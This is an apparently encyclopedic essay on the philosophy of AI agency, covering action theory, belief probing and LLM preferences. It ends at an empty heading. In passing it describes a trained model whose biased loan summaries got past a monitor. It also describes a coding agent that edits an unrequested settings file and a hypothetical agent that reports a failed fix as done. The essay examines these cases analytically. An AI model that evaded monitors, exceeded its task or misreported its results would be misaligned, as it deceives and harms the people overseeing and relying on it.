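# Whether digital artefacts have genuine, conditioned or illusory agency

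## What is being asked, and the three answers

Agency is the capacity to act. People have it, and many philosophers think animals do too. Stones and rivers lack it, even though they change. Computer scientists also call some software "agents", and companies have sold products as agents since language models began to run programs and send messages. These products are digital artefacts, which are made things that work by computation. A thermostat's controller is one, and so is a language model with access to a company's files. Philosophers disagree about whether any digital artefact acts. Some think that digital artefacts have agency of their own. Others think that they have it only through the people who design, instruct and use them, and a third group thinks that they only appear to act.

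### Three cases

Suppose a programmer's invoicing program prints the wrong month. She asks a coding agent, a product in which a language model reads and changes the files of a software project, to fix the bug. A few minutes later the faulty function has changed, and so has a settings file she never mentioned. The output ends with a message that the bug is fixed.

Who changed the settings file? The programmer did not choose the file and may not have known it existed. The engineers who trained the model never saw her project. The company that sells the product wrote the code that carried out the edit, but that code would have carried out almost any edit. That leaves the system, and people readily say "it changed my settings". But Wong points out in *Interrogating artificial agency* that people also speak of volcanoes destroying villages and detergents cleaning stains, and nobody infers that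 detergent does things as a person does.

Two simpler artefacts are useful for comparison with the coding agent. A thermostat compares the temperature of a room with a set value and switches the heating on or off. A chess program searches possible sequences of moves, scores the positions they lead to, and plays the move that scores best against the opponent's strongest replies. Its programmers wrote the search, but they usually cannot predict which move it will produce, and they may well lose to it. The thermostat has something like a goal and almost nothing else. The chess program has foresight, but only within chess, while the coding agent works on open-ended tasks and in words. An account of agency should explain why it classes all three together or separates them.

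### How a language-model agent works

A language model is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values, its parameters. It takes a stretch of text, cut into tokens (words or pieces of words), and gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. In pre-training, engineers adjust the parameters on an enormous body of text until the model gives high probability to the tokens that actually follow. If x₁, …, x_T are the tokens of a text and θ stands for the parameters, training minimises

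L(θ) = −Σₜ log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁; θ).

A program produces text by drawing one token according to the probabilities, adding it to the text and running the model again. A model at this stage continues documents, so if it is given a bug report, it may well produce a second bug report.

Engineers change that by fine-tuning the model, which means training it further on a smaller set of examples that pair requests with suitable responses. Wong describes how OpenAI combined this supervised training with reinforcement learning from human feedback for ChatGPT.

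Reinforcement learning trains a model on scores instead of the examples used in fine-tuning. The scores for the model's outputs can come from a person who compares two answers, a second model that predicts such comparisons, or, in programming, a set of tests that pass or fail. The training algorithm then adjusts the parameters to make high-scoring outputs more probable. In the general form, a learner receives a reward rₜ at each step t, and the algorithm searches for the policy (the rule that maps situations to outputs) with the highest expected total, E[Σₜ γᵗrₜ], where γ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. Because the total includes later rewards, an output can have instrumental value because of what it makes possible later. For example, opening the right file passes no test, but it makes passing more likely, so training makes the model more likely to open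 it. Wong, drawing on the philosopher Patrick Butlin, treats sensitivity to instrumental value as a reason to think that a reinforcement learner has goals of its own "in some sense".

The model is rewarded only during training. When it works on the invoice bug, its parameters normally stay the same and it receives no score. Any goal the coding agent has at that moment lies in the dispositions the model acquired in training and in the text it receives.

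That text begins with the company's standing instructions, followed by the programmer's request. An ordinary program, the tool loop, passes the text to the model and inspects the output. If the output contains a command in an agreed format, such as "open this file" or "run the tests", the program executes the command, adds the result to the text and calls the model again. The loop stops when an output contains no command. Memory is whatever text the system keeps, either the record of the current task or notes in files that the program can load later.

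In the invoice case, one output might contain a search for the function that prints the month, and the next a correction to that function. The tests still fail because the settings file holds an old date format. A later output contains an edit to that file, the tests pass, and the final output is the message that the programmer reads. She decides nothing about the settings file during this sequence. The sequence consists only of text, probabilities and a program that executes commands. People who disagree about whether such systems have agency can accept both statements.

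### Events, doings and actions

An event is anything that happens, such as a disk failure. A doing is an event in which one thing brings about a change, often in another. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Action* entry begins with a fire that burns a log, where the fire is active and the log is passive. Ants that build a nest are active in a richer sense than the fire, and a person who knits a sweater in a richer sense still, because she does it intentionally. An action is a doing in which something exercises its own agency. In Wong's examples, a person acts when she raises a hand in greeting, but not when the same hand rises because a magnetic pulse has stimulated her brain, even if the movements match.

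The coding agent's edit to the settings file is at least something it does, while a power cut that stops it is something that happens to it. More is needed to show that the edit is an action. Wong finds the contrast between an output that results from learning and one that results from a faulty circuit too weak for this, since it does not show that the learned output is active in any substantial way. A thermostat can malfunction too, and that hardly makes its normal switching an action.

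Philosophers of action have mostly asked which of a person's movements are actions, assuming that the person is an agent. Nobody can assume this of artificial systems. Wong therefore separates the problem of action (when is behaviour an exercise of agency?) from the problem of agenthood (can this system act at all?), and argues that we must settle agenthood first when a system's status is uncertain. If the coding agent cannot act, none of its outputs are actions.

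### Two meanings of "agent"

Computing defines "agent" broadly. Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's standard textbook, *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, counts a thing as an agent if it "can be viewed as" taking in information with sensors and acting on its surroundings with actuators, according to UMBC's lecture notes *Intelligent Agents*. Each agent implements a function f : S → A, where S is the set of all finite sequences of percepts, or inputs, and A is the set of available outputs. For the thermostat, the percepts are temperature readings, A has two members, and f depends only on the latest reading. For the coding agent, the percepts are the request and the result of each command, and the outputs are strings of text.

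The phrase "can be viewed as" makes the definition easy to meet. It requires no beliefs or wishes, and "acting" can mean just "producing an output that changes something", so all three cases qualify. The definition is adequate for an engineering textbook, but it isn't evidence that software acts, because it takes the disputed word "acting" for granted. Wong calls the textbook's premise that artificial systems are agents "entirely undefended".

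Engineers do not use the word consistently either. *Validity Is What You Need* (2025) traces its use from older work, which distinguished agents from mere programs by their pursuit of goals, to recent definitions of "agentic AI", which require more autonomy and the orchestration of components. It warns that the criteria are less precise than they look. Within software engineering, *(No) Separation of Concerns* (2026) cautions practitioners that "agency" in philosophy means something rather different from the autonomy and tool use that software engineers mean by it.

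The usual philosophical account of agency goes back to Elizabeth Anscombe and Donald Davidson, who wrote in the 1950s and 1960s. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Agency* entry explains that both took intentional action as the basic case and held that to act intentionally is to act for a reason. For Anscombe, an action is intentional when a certain sense of the question "Why?" applies to it, one that the agent can answer by giving reasons. Davidson added a claim about causes, which produced the standard theory of action. On this theory, an event is an intentional action if the agent's mental states, typically a desire and a belief, make it reasonable from the agent's point of view and cause it in the right way. Suppose Larry goes to Gus the barber because he wants a haircut and believes that Gus will give him one. He may also want a cream soda and believe that Gus sells it. On Davidson's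 view, the haircut is his reason and the soda is not, because only his desire for a haircut caused him to go.

Philosophers have not settled what "in the right way" requires. A climber wants to be rid of the man hanging on his rope, and knows that loosening his grip would do it. The thought so unnerves him that his grip loosens. His desire and belief caused the movement, but he did not let go intentionally.

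On Davidson's theory, whether an action is intentional also depends on how it is described. Someone flips a switch, lights the room and, without knowing it, alerts a burglar. For Davidson this is one action, intentional under the description "lighting the room" and unintentional under "alerting the burglar", and the person did both. Similarly, if the coding agent acts at all, its edit to the settings file might be intentional as "making the tests pass" and unintentional as "breaking a colleague's setup". The programmer's surprise at the edit therefore doesn't show whether the agent acted.

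On the standard theory, then, whether an artefact has agency depends on whether it has beliefs and desires. But the theory may not cover every kind of agency. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also describes minimal agency, which is goal-pursuing behaviour that needs no mental representation. Some philosophers attribute it to bacteria.

Computer scientists and philosophers still use "agency" differently. In May 2026 IVADO, an interdisciplinary AI consortium, brought the two groups together to compare their uses. *Comparative Perspectives on Agency* (Facal, 2026) reports the talks, which state positions more than they argue for them. Hugo Cossette-Lefebvre, a philosopher, said that agency in his discipline involves interactivity, adaptability and self-directedness, the pursuit of one's own ends, and that AI agents show the first two but have their goals assigned by other people. Tegan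 Maharaj, who works on AI safety, saw a problem of translation and offered technical indicators that come in degrees, such as long-term planning and direct impact on the world. Xabier Barandiaran, whose accounts of agency start from living organisms, suggested that current AI is intelligence without agency. Luciano Floridi, quoted by van Lier, has said nearly the reverse, calling language models "intelligence-free agents". They describe the same sort of system but define agency differently, since Barandiaran requires that an agent maintain itself and that outcomes matter to it, while Floridi requires an ability to act that needs no understanding.

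### The three answers

An artefact has genuine agency if the agency belongs to the artefact itself, whatever its origin. It has conditioned agency if it has agency only through the people who design it, instruct it, delegate to it or use it. Its agency is illusory if it appears to act but does not.

| Answer | Does the artefact act? | Does it have agency only through people? | The edit to the settings file |
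|---|---|---|---|
| Genuine | Yes | No, though people may have caused it to exist | The system changed the file |
| Conditioned | Yes | Yes | The system changed the file, but only as the programmer's or the company's instrument or delegate |
| Illusory | No | The question does not arise | People set off a process, and the file changed |

Writers do not always make clear which answer they are giving. Formosa, Hipólito and Montefiore (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence (AI) and the Relationship between Agency, Autonomy, and Moral Patiency*, deny that current systems have "genuine agency", arguing that these systems operate within the limits of pre-programmed objectives. Taken alone, that argument is compatible with both the view that the systems act for their designers and the view that they do not act. Keshet (2026), in *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing*, comes closer to stating the illusory answer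 plainly. Keshet argues that a language model is fully characterised by a probabilistic mapping from inputs to outputs, that its apparent meaning and purpose derive from people, and that drawing a token at random is not choosing.

The answers also depend on which kind of agency is meant. At the IVADO symposium, the philosopher Jeff Sebo distinguished three kinds. Minimal agency involves goal-directed behaviour and some adaptive autonomy. Intentional agency adds beliefs, desires and intentions, and rational agency adds the ability to reflect on those states and revise them for reasons. Someone could consistently hold that the chess program has genuine minimal agency but that its intentional agency is an illusion. Sebo advised against asking "is it really an agent?" because the question does not distinguish between these kinds.

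Wong sorts the literature more coarsely, into sceptics and believers. The sceptics treat all talk of AI doing things as a manner of speaking, as with the detergent. The believers, among whom Wong counts Floridi as well as Russell and Norvig, have ethical or practical reasons for speaking of artificial agents, but they do not ask how artificial agency is possible. On this reading, the two camps disagree about whether the verbs are literal, and neither has done the work needed to settle it. Wong thinks this work requires evidence from both behaviour and internal architecture. Behaviour alone misleads because people attribute agency even to moving triangles on a screen, while judging by architecture alone tends to favour whatever resembles human reason or an animal's nervous system.

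Wong applied both tests to ChatGPT and attributed researchers' doubts partly to its weak results on ARC, a set of visual puzzles that test abstraction, and partly to ignorance of how its training produces its abilities. Later models have scored far higher on the first version of ARC, so the first reason no longer holds, but the second does not depend on test scores.

### Four senses of "conditioned"

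Calling an artefact's agency "conditioned" may mean that designers caused it, that current instructions steer it, that the artefact acts on someone's behalf, or that the agency exists only while the artefact is in use. These claims rule out very different things.

Designers cause every artefact to be as it is, and this is compatible with genuine agency. Evolution, parents and schools cause people to be as they are, and people still act. List (2025), in *Can AI systems have free will?*, similarly argues that nobody would have free will if it required control over everything that had shaped one's character. Sebo likewise warned the IVADO audience against holding AI to stricter standards than humans, whom biology and socialisation also shape. An argument that artefacts lack agency because they are manufactured therefore needs another premise about what is special about design. Perhaps it matters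 that designers choose an artefact's goals deliberately, whereas evolution chooses nothing. Perhaps goals matter to an organism but cannot matter to a machine. Or perhaps programming fixes behaviour more rigidly than upbringing does, which seems to be the idea behind Formosa and colleagues' argument. Any of these might be true, but none follows from the fact that engineers built the artefact.

Current instructions control some systems more than others. The set value fixes nearly everything the thermostat does, while the request about the invoices left open what the coding agent would do with the settings file. People can follow instructions and still have agency, since an employee whose manager sets all her tasks still acts all day. Unlike the coding agent, she has projects of her own outside work. The agent's tool loop runs only when a person, or a timer set by a person, starts it. If this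 difference rules out genuine agency, the reason must be that the agent has no projects of its own, since the employee receives instructions too.

Wong quotes the information-systems researcher Pär Ågerfalk, who holds that a machine has digital agency if it can operate on its own "on behalf of humans, organisations and institutions". A solicitor who signs for a client still does the signing herself, so delegated agency, the capacity to carry out another's intentions, concerns whom an action is for. Wong concludes that artificial agents can act even if their agency is parasitic on human agency, and that someone has to explain what their acting consists in.

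The claim that agency exists only in use is much stronger. Noller, in *Extended human agency*, understands AI as an extension of human agency, a purposive relationship between human and artificial performances. If agency exists only in that relationship, the coding agent has none on its own, which contradicts the genuine answer. Holtgrave (2025), in *An Agent or a Tool?*, goes further towards the illusory answer, arguing that people still do what they always did, only by different means, and that those who see an agent in the machine lack practical knowledge of it. The edit to the settings file is difficult to explain on this view. The programmer neither wanted the edit nor knew of it, and if it still counts as something she did "by different means", then so does anything else her tools happen to cause.

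### Responsibility, free will and consciousness

A toddler who throws a cup is acting, though nobody holds her morally responsible. The law also treats agency and responsibility separately. Fourie (2026), in *A three-dimensional typology of agency for advanced AI systems*, distinguishes moral agency, which concerns inner motivation, from legal agency, the ability to create or change rights and duties through one's actions. A corporation has legal agency whatever one thinks of its inner life. Fourie objects that focusing on moral agency sets the threshold for agency in general too high. This objection is relevant to Keshet, who argues from the kind of agency that moral responsibility requires, which involves commitments the agent owns. If Keshet's argument works, language models lack that kind of agency, but it remains open whether a chess program acts in some less demanding sense.

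On List's account, free will requires more than agency. The bearer must be an intentional agent, have alternative courses of action open to it, and control what it does through its own intentional states. An artefact could meet the first condition and fail the others, so showing that it is an agent would not settle whether it has free will.

Consciousness is harder to set aside, because some philosophers think that nothing can act without it. At the IVADO symposium, Patricia Gautrin, a researcher in AI ethics, noted that if agency requires subjective experience, even very sophisticated systems may lack genuine moral agency. Maharaj replied in effect that the forms of agency that matter for governance and safety do not require experience. He added that researchers can describe agency in terms of observable characteristics but have no accepted computational equivalent for consciousness. Whether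 action requires experience is therefore a substantive question about agency, and a definition that included or excluded consciousness would settle it without an argument.

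## Whether machines have beliefs, desires and intentions

The most direct argument that artefacts have genuine agency has two premises. The first is the standard theory of action, which holds that agents act when their beliefs and desires cause their behaviour in the right way. The second is that some artefacts have states that play the roles of belief and desire. It follows that some artefacts act. A critic can reject the first premise by holding that action also requires life or consciousness, but most of the debate about language models is over whether they have such states.

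The second step is less extravagant than it sounds because it relies on undemanding definitions. List defines a belief as a representation of what things are like, a desire as a representation of a target state or a ranking of possible states, and an intention as a plan that the agent has settled on. These definitions specify functions without specifying what must perform them. The remaining questions are whether anything in an artefact performs these functions and how an observer could tell.

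### Dennett's stance and List's revision

The philosopher Daniel Dennett distinguished three ways of predicting a system such as a chess program. From the physical stance, an observer calculates the currents in the processor. From the design stance, she reads the code and assumes that it works as its programmers meant it to. From the intentional stance, she assumes that the program wants to win and knows where the pieces stand, and asks what a sensible player with that aim would do. If the program's queen is under attack, she can predict that it will probably move or protect the queen. Only the intentional stance is practical for someone playing against the program during a game.

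Dennett thought that if we can successfully predict a system's behaviour by attributing beliefs and desires to it, then it has them. In a definition that List quotes, anything "usefully and voluminously predictable from the intentional stance" is an intentional system. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) gives a chess example that shows how little this requires of a system's internal workings. A program may often play discovered attacks, moves in which one piece steps aside so that the piece behind it attacks something. An opponent who notices the habit can plan around it. Yet the program may contain no representation of discovered attacks, because its search can find each one separately.

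Dennett holds that a system has beliefs and desires if attributing them helps predict its behaviour. Thermostats are a problem for this view, since anyone can predict one by supposing that it wants the room at 20 degrees. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *AI Wellbeing*, report his answer that a system's beliefs and desires must explain its behaviour better than its physics or design does, and that attributing them to a thermostat adds nothing to the explanation.

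List thinks many people will still find Dennett's criterion too dependent on the interpreter. He keeps the test, but if people can explain a system well only by treating it as an agent, he takes this as evidence of agency rather than as what agency consists in. Similarly, physicists' success in explaining falling bodies by assuming gravity is evidence that gravity exists, though gravity does not consist in anyone's explanations.

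On this version, the chess program is a weaker candidate for agency. List points out that an observer can describe it as a deterministic system whose states are board positions, with a rule that takes each position to the next. This description doesn't mention choice, so he sees no need to treat the program as a choosing agent. He concedes in a footnote that if the rule can only be stated by reference to the program's scoring function, the description may still involve a goal.

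A language model can be redescribed in the same way, as Keshet does when he calls it a probabilistic mapping from inputs to outputs. List would answer that a system may be so complex that explaining it without beliefs and goals becomes practically infeasible. But nobody can run a chess program's search in their head either. If "feasible" means that a compact rule exists, the chess program can be explained without beliefs and goals, though the language model may not be. If it means that people can use the rule to predict the system, neither can. List seems to rely on the first meaning when he treats the two systems differently, and he doesn't say why compactness should matter to whether something is an agent.

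### List's conditions, applied to the coding agent

List's three conditions for free will are intentional agency, alternative possibilities and causal control. They are also relevant to agency, because explaining behaviour by beliefs and desires presupposes that the agent had options and that its beliefs and desires made a difference to what it did.

In the invoice case, the request and the failing tests seem to supply the goal that intentional agency requires, and the file contents and test results seem to supply the beliefs.

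List's second condition, alternative possibilities, looks harder for machines to meet because computers run deterministic operations. List replies that what is possible depends on the level of description. Suppose that two detailed states of the hardware, s₁ and s₂, both count as the same state m at the level of beliefs and goals. Fixed rules lead from s₁ to an edit of the settings file, and from s₂ to a question for the programmer. Only the edit is possible given s₁, but both actions are possible given m. Keshet objects that drawing a token at random is not choosing, but this does not answer List's argument, which does not locate the alternatives in the random draw. However, alternatives of this kind are easy to find, since a coarse enough description of the weather also leaves several outcomes open. List excludes the weather by counting only systems that are best explained as choosing agents,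 so his second condition depends heavily on the first.

Causal control requires that a mental state be the difference-making cause of the action. List states two counterfactuals that must both be true, here adapted to the edit:

1. If the coding agent did not have the goal of passing the tests, it would not edit the settings file.
2. If it had that goal in other similar circumstances, it would also edit the file.

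An engineer could check both. For the first, she asks the agent only to explain the bug and sees whether it still edits the code. For the second, she keeps the original task but rewords the request, renames some variables and runs the agent again. If the agent still makes the edit after these changes, the goal explains it better than any detail of the text does. But if renaming a variable is enough to stop the edit, the details explain it.

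However, a trained reflex could also pass both checks. The word "tests" next to a date error may make that edit probable. To tell a reflex from a goal, the engineer needs a case where the usual edit doesn't help, for instance because the old date format is in an unusual place. A system with the goal should then look elsewhere for the error.

Smith and colleagues describe the same problem in animals. A dog whines at the door, then plays in the garden when its owner lets it out. It may have meant to make the owner think it needed the toilet, or it may just have learned that whining opens doors. Watching what it does when the owner is plainly sceptical would help to decide. Their machine-learning example is a model trained by reinforcement learning to summarise loan applications. The training rewarded it for favouring certain nationalities, while a monitor penalised any mention of nationality.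 The model came to describe disfavoured applicants in more critical language, which got past the monitor. This could be a plan to conceal something, or just a habit of using harsher wording. They expect it is a habit, given how narrow the training was, but say that only further investigation could tell.

A series of experiments can test whether a system has a goal, and the answer can be a matter of degree. Formal measures of goal-directedness quantify related comparisons.

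### Language agents and theories of belief

Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini ask what existing theories of belief and desire imply about artefacts. Their main example is a group of language agents that Park and colleagues built in 2023 for a simulated town called Smallville. Each agent consists of a language model and a program that keeps a "memory stream", a file of English sentences. The file begins with a backstory that includes the agent's goals, and the program adds a sentence for each thing the agent observes. The model rates the memories for importance, draws general conclusions from them, writes a plan for the day and can revise it as things happen. One agent, whose backstory included the goal of planning a Valentine's Day party, met every resident, invited them, asked what activities they would like and worked the answers into the plan.

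Is the sentence about the party a desire? The theories differ over what that would take.

| Theory | What belief or desire takes | Do language agents qualify? |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow dispositionalism (Stalnaker, Marcus) | Dispositions to act, and to form other states, as someone with that belief or desire would | Yes |
| Interpretationism (Davidson, Dennett) | Behaviour that makes sense as rational in the light of the belief or desire | Yes |
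| Representationalism (Fodor) | Inner states that have content, cause behaviour and largely obey everyday psychology | Yes |
| Lewis's functionalism | Whatever states fit the commonplaces of everyday psychology | Yes |
| Wide dispositionalism (Schwitzgebel) | The dispositions above, plus dispositions to conscious experience | Borderline at best, if they have no experience |
| Hedonic theory of desire | A disposition to take pleasure in its seeming that the desired thing is so | No desires, if they have no experience |
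| Psychofunctionalism | The roles that an empirical theory of human cognition assigns to belief and desire | Perhaps not |

Resistance to the idea that machines have beliefs and desires comes from theories that require experience and from psychofunctionalism, which takes human cognition as its template. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini consider the theories that require experience poorly motivated. They argue that if intelligent aliens arrived, people could know that the aliens had beliefs before knowing whether they were conscious. They also mention the familiar objection that psychofunctionalism is chauvinistic because it rules out minds merely for being built differently from human ones.

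Representationalism matters most here because it is probably the majority view among philosophers of mind and because it concerns a system's internal states. The Smallville agents readily satisfy it. Their sentences have content and guide what they do, so Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini conclude that English is these agents' language of thought. But English sentences in a file have meaning because people use English, so their intentionality looks derived. Whether they also mean something to the system is the dispute behind John Searle's Chinese Room. Park and colleagues also designed the program so that these sentences would function as beliefs and desires. That doesn't make the states fake, but finding belief-like roles in a system built around them reveals little. Finding such states in the language model itself, where nobody had put them, would be more informative.

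### Can predicting words produce beliefs?

Emily Bender and colleagues argued in 2021 that a language model is a "stochastic parrot" that stitches together word sequences according to statistics about how words combine, with no reference to meaning and no model of the world. Murray Shanahan similarly argued in 2022 that a bare language model only models which words are likely to follow which, so its internal mechanisms cannot be sensitive to whether a sentence is true.

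Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, reply that this confuses what a system is for with how it does it. They compare the model with an investor who cares only about profit. Nobody would infer that she has no beliefs about companies, since she needs them to make money. Decision theory makes the point exact. An agent that maximises expected utility picks the act a with the highest value of

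EU(a) = Σₛ p(s) · u(a, s),

where s ranges over the ways the world might be, p gives their probabilities and u gives the value of each result. The agent cares about u alone, yet it can't do without p, which plays the role of belief. Similarly, a model that keeps track of what is true may predict text better than one that doesn't.

This shows that beliefs could arise from training on prediction, which is all Levinstein and Herrmann claim. They cite evolutionary models in which creatures do better without forming beliefs. They conclude that whether language models have beliefs is largely an empirical question.

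*Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (Goldstein and Levinstein, 2026) argues that the evidence now favours the view that language models have internal representations. Some of its main evidence comes from an experiment with the board game Othello. Li and colleagues trained a language model only on lists of moves, without the rules or any picture of a board. They then trained probes, small classifiers that take a model's internal activations as input, to guess whether each of the 64 squares was black, white or empty. The probes were wrong only 1.7% of the time. The model also played equally well in games that began with an opening move absent from its training data, so it had not just memorised games. Later researchers found that the model may pick its moves with thousands of narrow rules instead of a few general ones, which Goldstein and Levinstein admit looks less like thinking.

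A board position is very different from a belief about the world, and early attempts to find such beliefs went badly. Levinstein and Herrmann trained probes to tell true sentences from false ones, and these classified 81 to 83% of a set of scientific facts correctly, depending on the layer of the model. On the negated sentences, such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun", accuracy fell to between 37 and 41%, which is worse than chance. Training on more data, including negated sentences about companies, raised it only to between 53 and 60%. A second method, which looks for internal patterns that assign opposite values to a sentence and its negation, scored between 50 and 57% on the model LLaMA 30b and mostly detected which sentences contained a "not".

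Even a successful probe would not be enough to show that a system has beliefs. Levinstein and Herrmann imagine a man whose uncle is always wrong about share prices. The man predicts the market well by reversing his uncle's forecasts, but the reversed forecasts are not what his uncle believes. Levinstein and Herrmann therefore adopt Jacqueline Harding's three conditions for an internal pattern to represent something: the pattern must carry information about the thing, the system must use that information, and the pattern must be able to misrepresent the thing. The reversed forecasts fail the second condition because the uncle never uses them.

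Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, proposed conditions under which a representation in a language model counts as belief-like. *LLM Beliefs Are in Their Heads* (2026) tests models against four such criteria. In large models, internal states tracked truth strongly (accuracy). Shifting the activations along a direction found by a probe reliably changed the model's later behaviour (use). Probes trained on varied data found directions that held across subjects (uniformity). Coherence, roughly whether the states fit together as a rational believer's would, was moderate at best. The results were most encouraging for single attention heads, the components that carry information from one token to another. The evidence for beliefs is considerably stronger than it was in 2023. The result on use matters most, because it distinguishes a model's beliefs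 from information that an outsider can read from its activations but the model doesn't use.

The philosopher Grace Helton holds that a state is a belief only if its owner can revise it in response to strong contrary evidence. This might seem to rule out beliefs in a deployed model, whose parameters normally stay fixed. Goldstein and Levinstein answer that the revision happens in the activations. When a failed test enters the coding agent's text, later outputs reflect it. On this view, the agent has beliefs that respond to evidence during a task, but loses them afterwards unless the program saves a note.

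### Do language models have coherent preferences?

Beliefs alone don't make an agent. An encyclopaedia contains many truths and wants nothing.

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, tested 23 language models for something like desires. They wrote 500 short descriptions of possible states of the world, such as "You receive a pet parrot", and asked each model to choose between pairs of them by answering only "A" or "B". They asked in both orders and repeated the questions to estimate how often the model chose x over y. To these frequencies they fitted a model in which the utility of each outcome varies around a mean μ with variance σ²:

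P(x ≻ y) = Φ( (μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)) ),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If two means differ by 1 and both variances are 0.5, for example, the model should pick the better outcome about 84% of the time. A close fit means that a single scale of value accounts for the choices.

The fit improved as models became larger. The researchers also looked for cycles, in which a model prefers x to y, y to z and z to x. Random answers would give a cycle in a quarter of all triples, but the largest models produced them in less than 1%. When asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a museum fire, the largest models named their highest-ranked option in more than 60% of cases.

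In an experiment relevant to planning, Mazeika and colleagues wrote 20 small scenarios, each with two starting situations, two final outcomes and stated probabilities of getting from one to the other. Larger models valued the starting situations roughly according to the outcomes they were likely to lead to. The effect disappeared when the researchers replaced the stated probabilities with unrealistic ones. The models thus seemed to rank some situations as means to an end, as we would expect if they had instrumental values.

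These results are the best quantitative evidence available that language models want things, but they don't establish it. Averaging over both orders of the options hides some inconsistency, since a model that always answered "A" would look indifferent to everything. That can't explain the larger models' results, because those models were both more decisive and less prone to cycles. A bigger problem is that every test measured a model's answers, and none gave it a chance to try to bring about the outcomes it ranked highly. Mazeika and colleagues also found that different models' rankings converge as the models grow, which they attribute to overlapping training data. A model that had learned what people usually say about pets and paintings would also give orderly answers, whether or not it cared about either.

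### Inconsistent answers

Goldstein and Levinstein consider instability potentially the most serious threat to the idea that language models have minds. Shanahan and others have observed that a slight change in a question can greatly change the answer, which makes it hard to see the outputs as different means to one goal. Smith and colleagues add that context seems to alter a model's beliefs themselves. A model that contradicts an earlier statement may be lying, playing a part that the prompt suggested, or treating the new prompt as information about the world. An observer often cannot tell which from the transcript alone.

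Mazeika and colleagues show that preferences are orderly when researchers ask in a fixed format and average the answers. This doesn't resolve the problem, which is about what happens to those preferences when the context changes.

Some changes in behaviour are reasonable. Mei and colleagues had ChatGPT play the Ultimatum Game, in which a proposer suggests how to split a sum and both players get nothing if the responder refuses. The GPT-3 version offered more after it had played the responder. The GPT-4 version did not change its offer, but it demanded less as responder after it had played the proposer. Goldstein and Levinstein read this as a sign of strategic reasoning, but a sceptic could equally call it drift. The answer depends on whether the new behaviour has a reason that also explains the system's other choices, and two shifts in one game are too few to show that it does.

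One reply, which Goldstein and Levinstein think is worth developing, is that each conversation produces a separate agent with its own beliefs and desires. On this view, a model that writes poetry on Monday and plays chess on Tuesday has not changed its mind, because each conversation had a different agent. This fits the invoice case well, since the coding agent needs a steady goal for as long as the repair takes, and what the same model would output for another customer hardly matters. But the reply makes these agents very short-lived and raises the question of whether the agent is the model, the conversation or a persona.

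The reply also does not help if the instability occurs within a single task. Goldstein and Levinstein cite Raphaël Millière's argument that current training produces shallow tendencies that depend on the prompt. Pre-training, fine-tuning, the company's instructions and the user's request all influence the output, with no clear order of priority. If so, the edit to the settings file might come from separate dispositions that happened to favour the same action. Goldstein and Levinstein raise two other doubts about coding agents, that users set the agents' goals and that the agents start each session afresh. The first concerns whose goals they are, and saved notes partly answer the second. Millière's argument is more fundamental because, if it is right, there may be no single goal to attribute.

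### Saying and doing

People judge what someone really believes by comparing that person's words with their actions. Smith and colleagues describe belief, desire and action as a triad in which an observer who knows two can infer the third. Biologists can usually guess what an animal wants (food, safety, a mate) and see what it does, so they can work out what it believes. A chatbot's beliefs and desires are both uncertain, and its only actions are utterances. If it asserts one thing and later the opposite, observers have no other actions to help them tell which it believed.

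That is a problem of evidence and doesn't show that chatbots believe nothing. Goldstein and Levinstein note that a person who lived entirely through text could still have beliefs and desires. The problem is also smaller when a system has tools. Suppose the coding agent's last test run failed but its final message reported that the bug was fixed. The message would conflict with a result the agent had received, and an investigator could ask whether the agent went on to behave as if the bug remained, for example by leaving a workaround in the code. Goldstein and Levinstein find coding agents striking for a similar reason. These systems break an objective into parts, often write out a list of steps, follow it and try something else when a step fails. Goldstein and Levinstein still leave open whether language models have stable enough dispositions to act. Goldstein's earlier work with Kirk-Giannini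 reached a firmer conclusion, but about agents whose goals and memories were stored in files that anyone could read.

A model's written plan is a good candidate for an intention because it is both an utterance and part of the text from which the model produces its next output. Smith and colleagues judged in 2025 that models could carry out complicated plans only by first producing long chains of thought, the intermediate reasoning that a model writes before it answers. List's counterfactuals apply directly to such plans. An engineer can delete or replace a step and see whether the agent's behaviour changes to match. If it doesn't, the plan was not guiding the behaviour.

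### Is talk of belief a useful fiction?

A critic can accept all this and still say that beliefs and goals are just convenient ways to describe what is really an algorithm. List answers that a low-level description doesn't make a higher-level one false. A person is also a mass of cells exchanging electrical signals, but we don't conclude that her reasons for voting are fictional. Software engineers couldn't work without describing computers as running applications, even though physically the machines only switch currents. List also argues that if we have to treat a system as an agent to explain it, that is evidence that it is one.

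List's answer deals with critics who think that mechanism as such rules out belief, but it is weaker against those who have another explanation of why the stance works. Audiences predict Hamlet's behaviour well by attributing beliefs and desires to him, although he has none. Language models learn from text written by and about people, so their outputs might resemble a believer's in the way that an actor's lines do. Smith and colleagues point out that models readily take a description of a situation as a cue to play a role. Successful predictions of a model's outputs would then be evidence that it portrays a character well, but not yet that it has beliefs of its own.

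Interventions on a model's internal states are a better guide than predictions to whether it has beliefs, desires or intentions. If an engineer can find a state that tracks what is true, and changing it changes what the system does next, then "belief" refers to something with a causal role in the system. *LLM Beliefs Are in Their Heads* offers evidence of this kind for belief. The evidence for desire is weaker. Mazeika and colleagues could predict a model's preferences from its activations, increasingly well in larger models. This meets Harding's condition that a state carry information, but prediction alone does not show that the model uses those states when it acts.

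## How goal pursuit is defined and measured

A bacterium swims away from a poison, though few people think it wants to escape as a person would. If pursuing a goal in this sense is enough for minimal agency, artefacts might be agents even though the evidence that language models have desires is weak. But an account of goal pursuit must not count too many things as agents. A stone rolling downhill reliably reaches the bottom, and a heart reliably pumps blood, yet neither is an agent. Some accounts define goal pursuit by how a system came to behave as it does, and others by how well attributing a goal to the system predicts its behaviour.

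### Butlin's criterion

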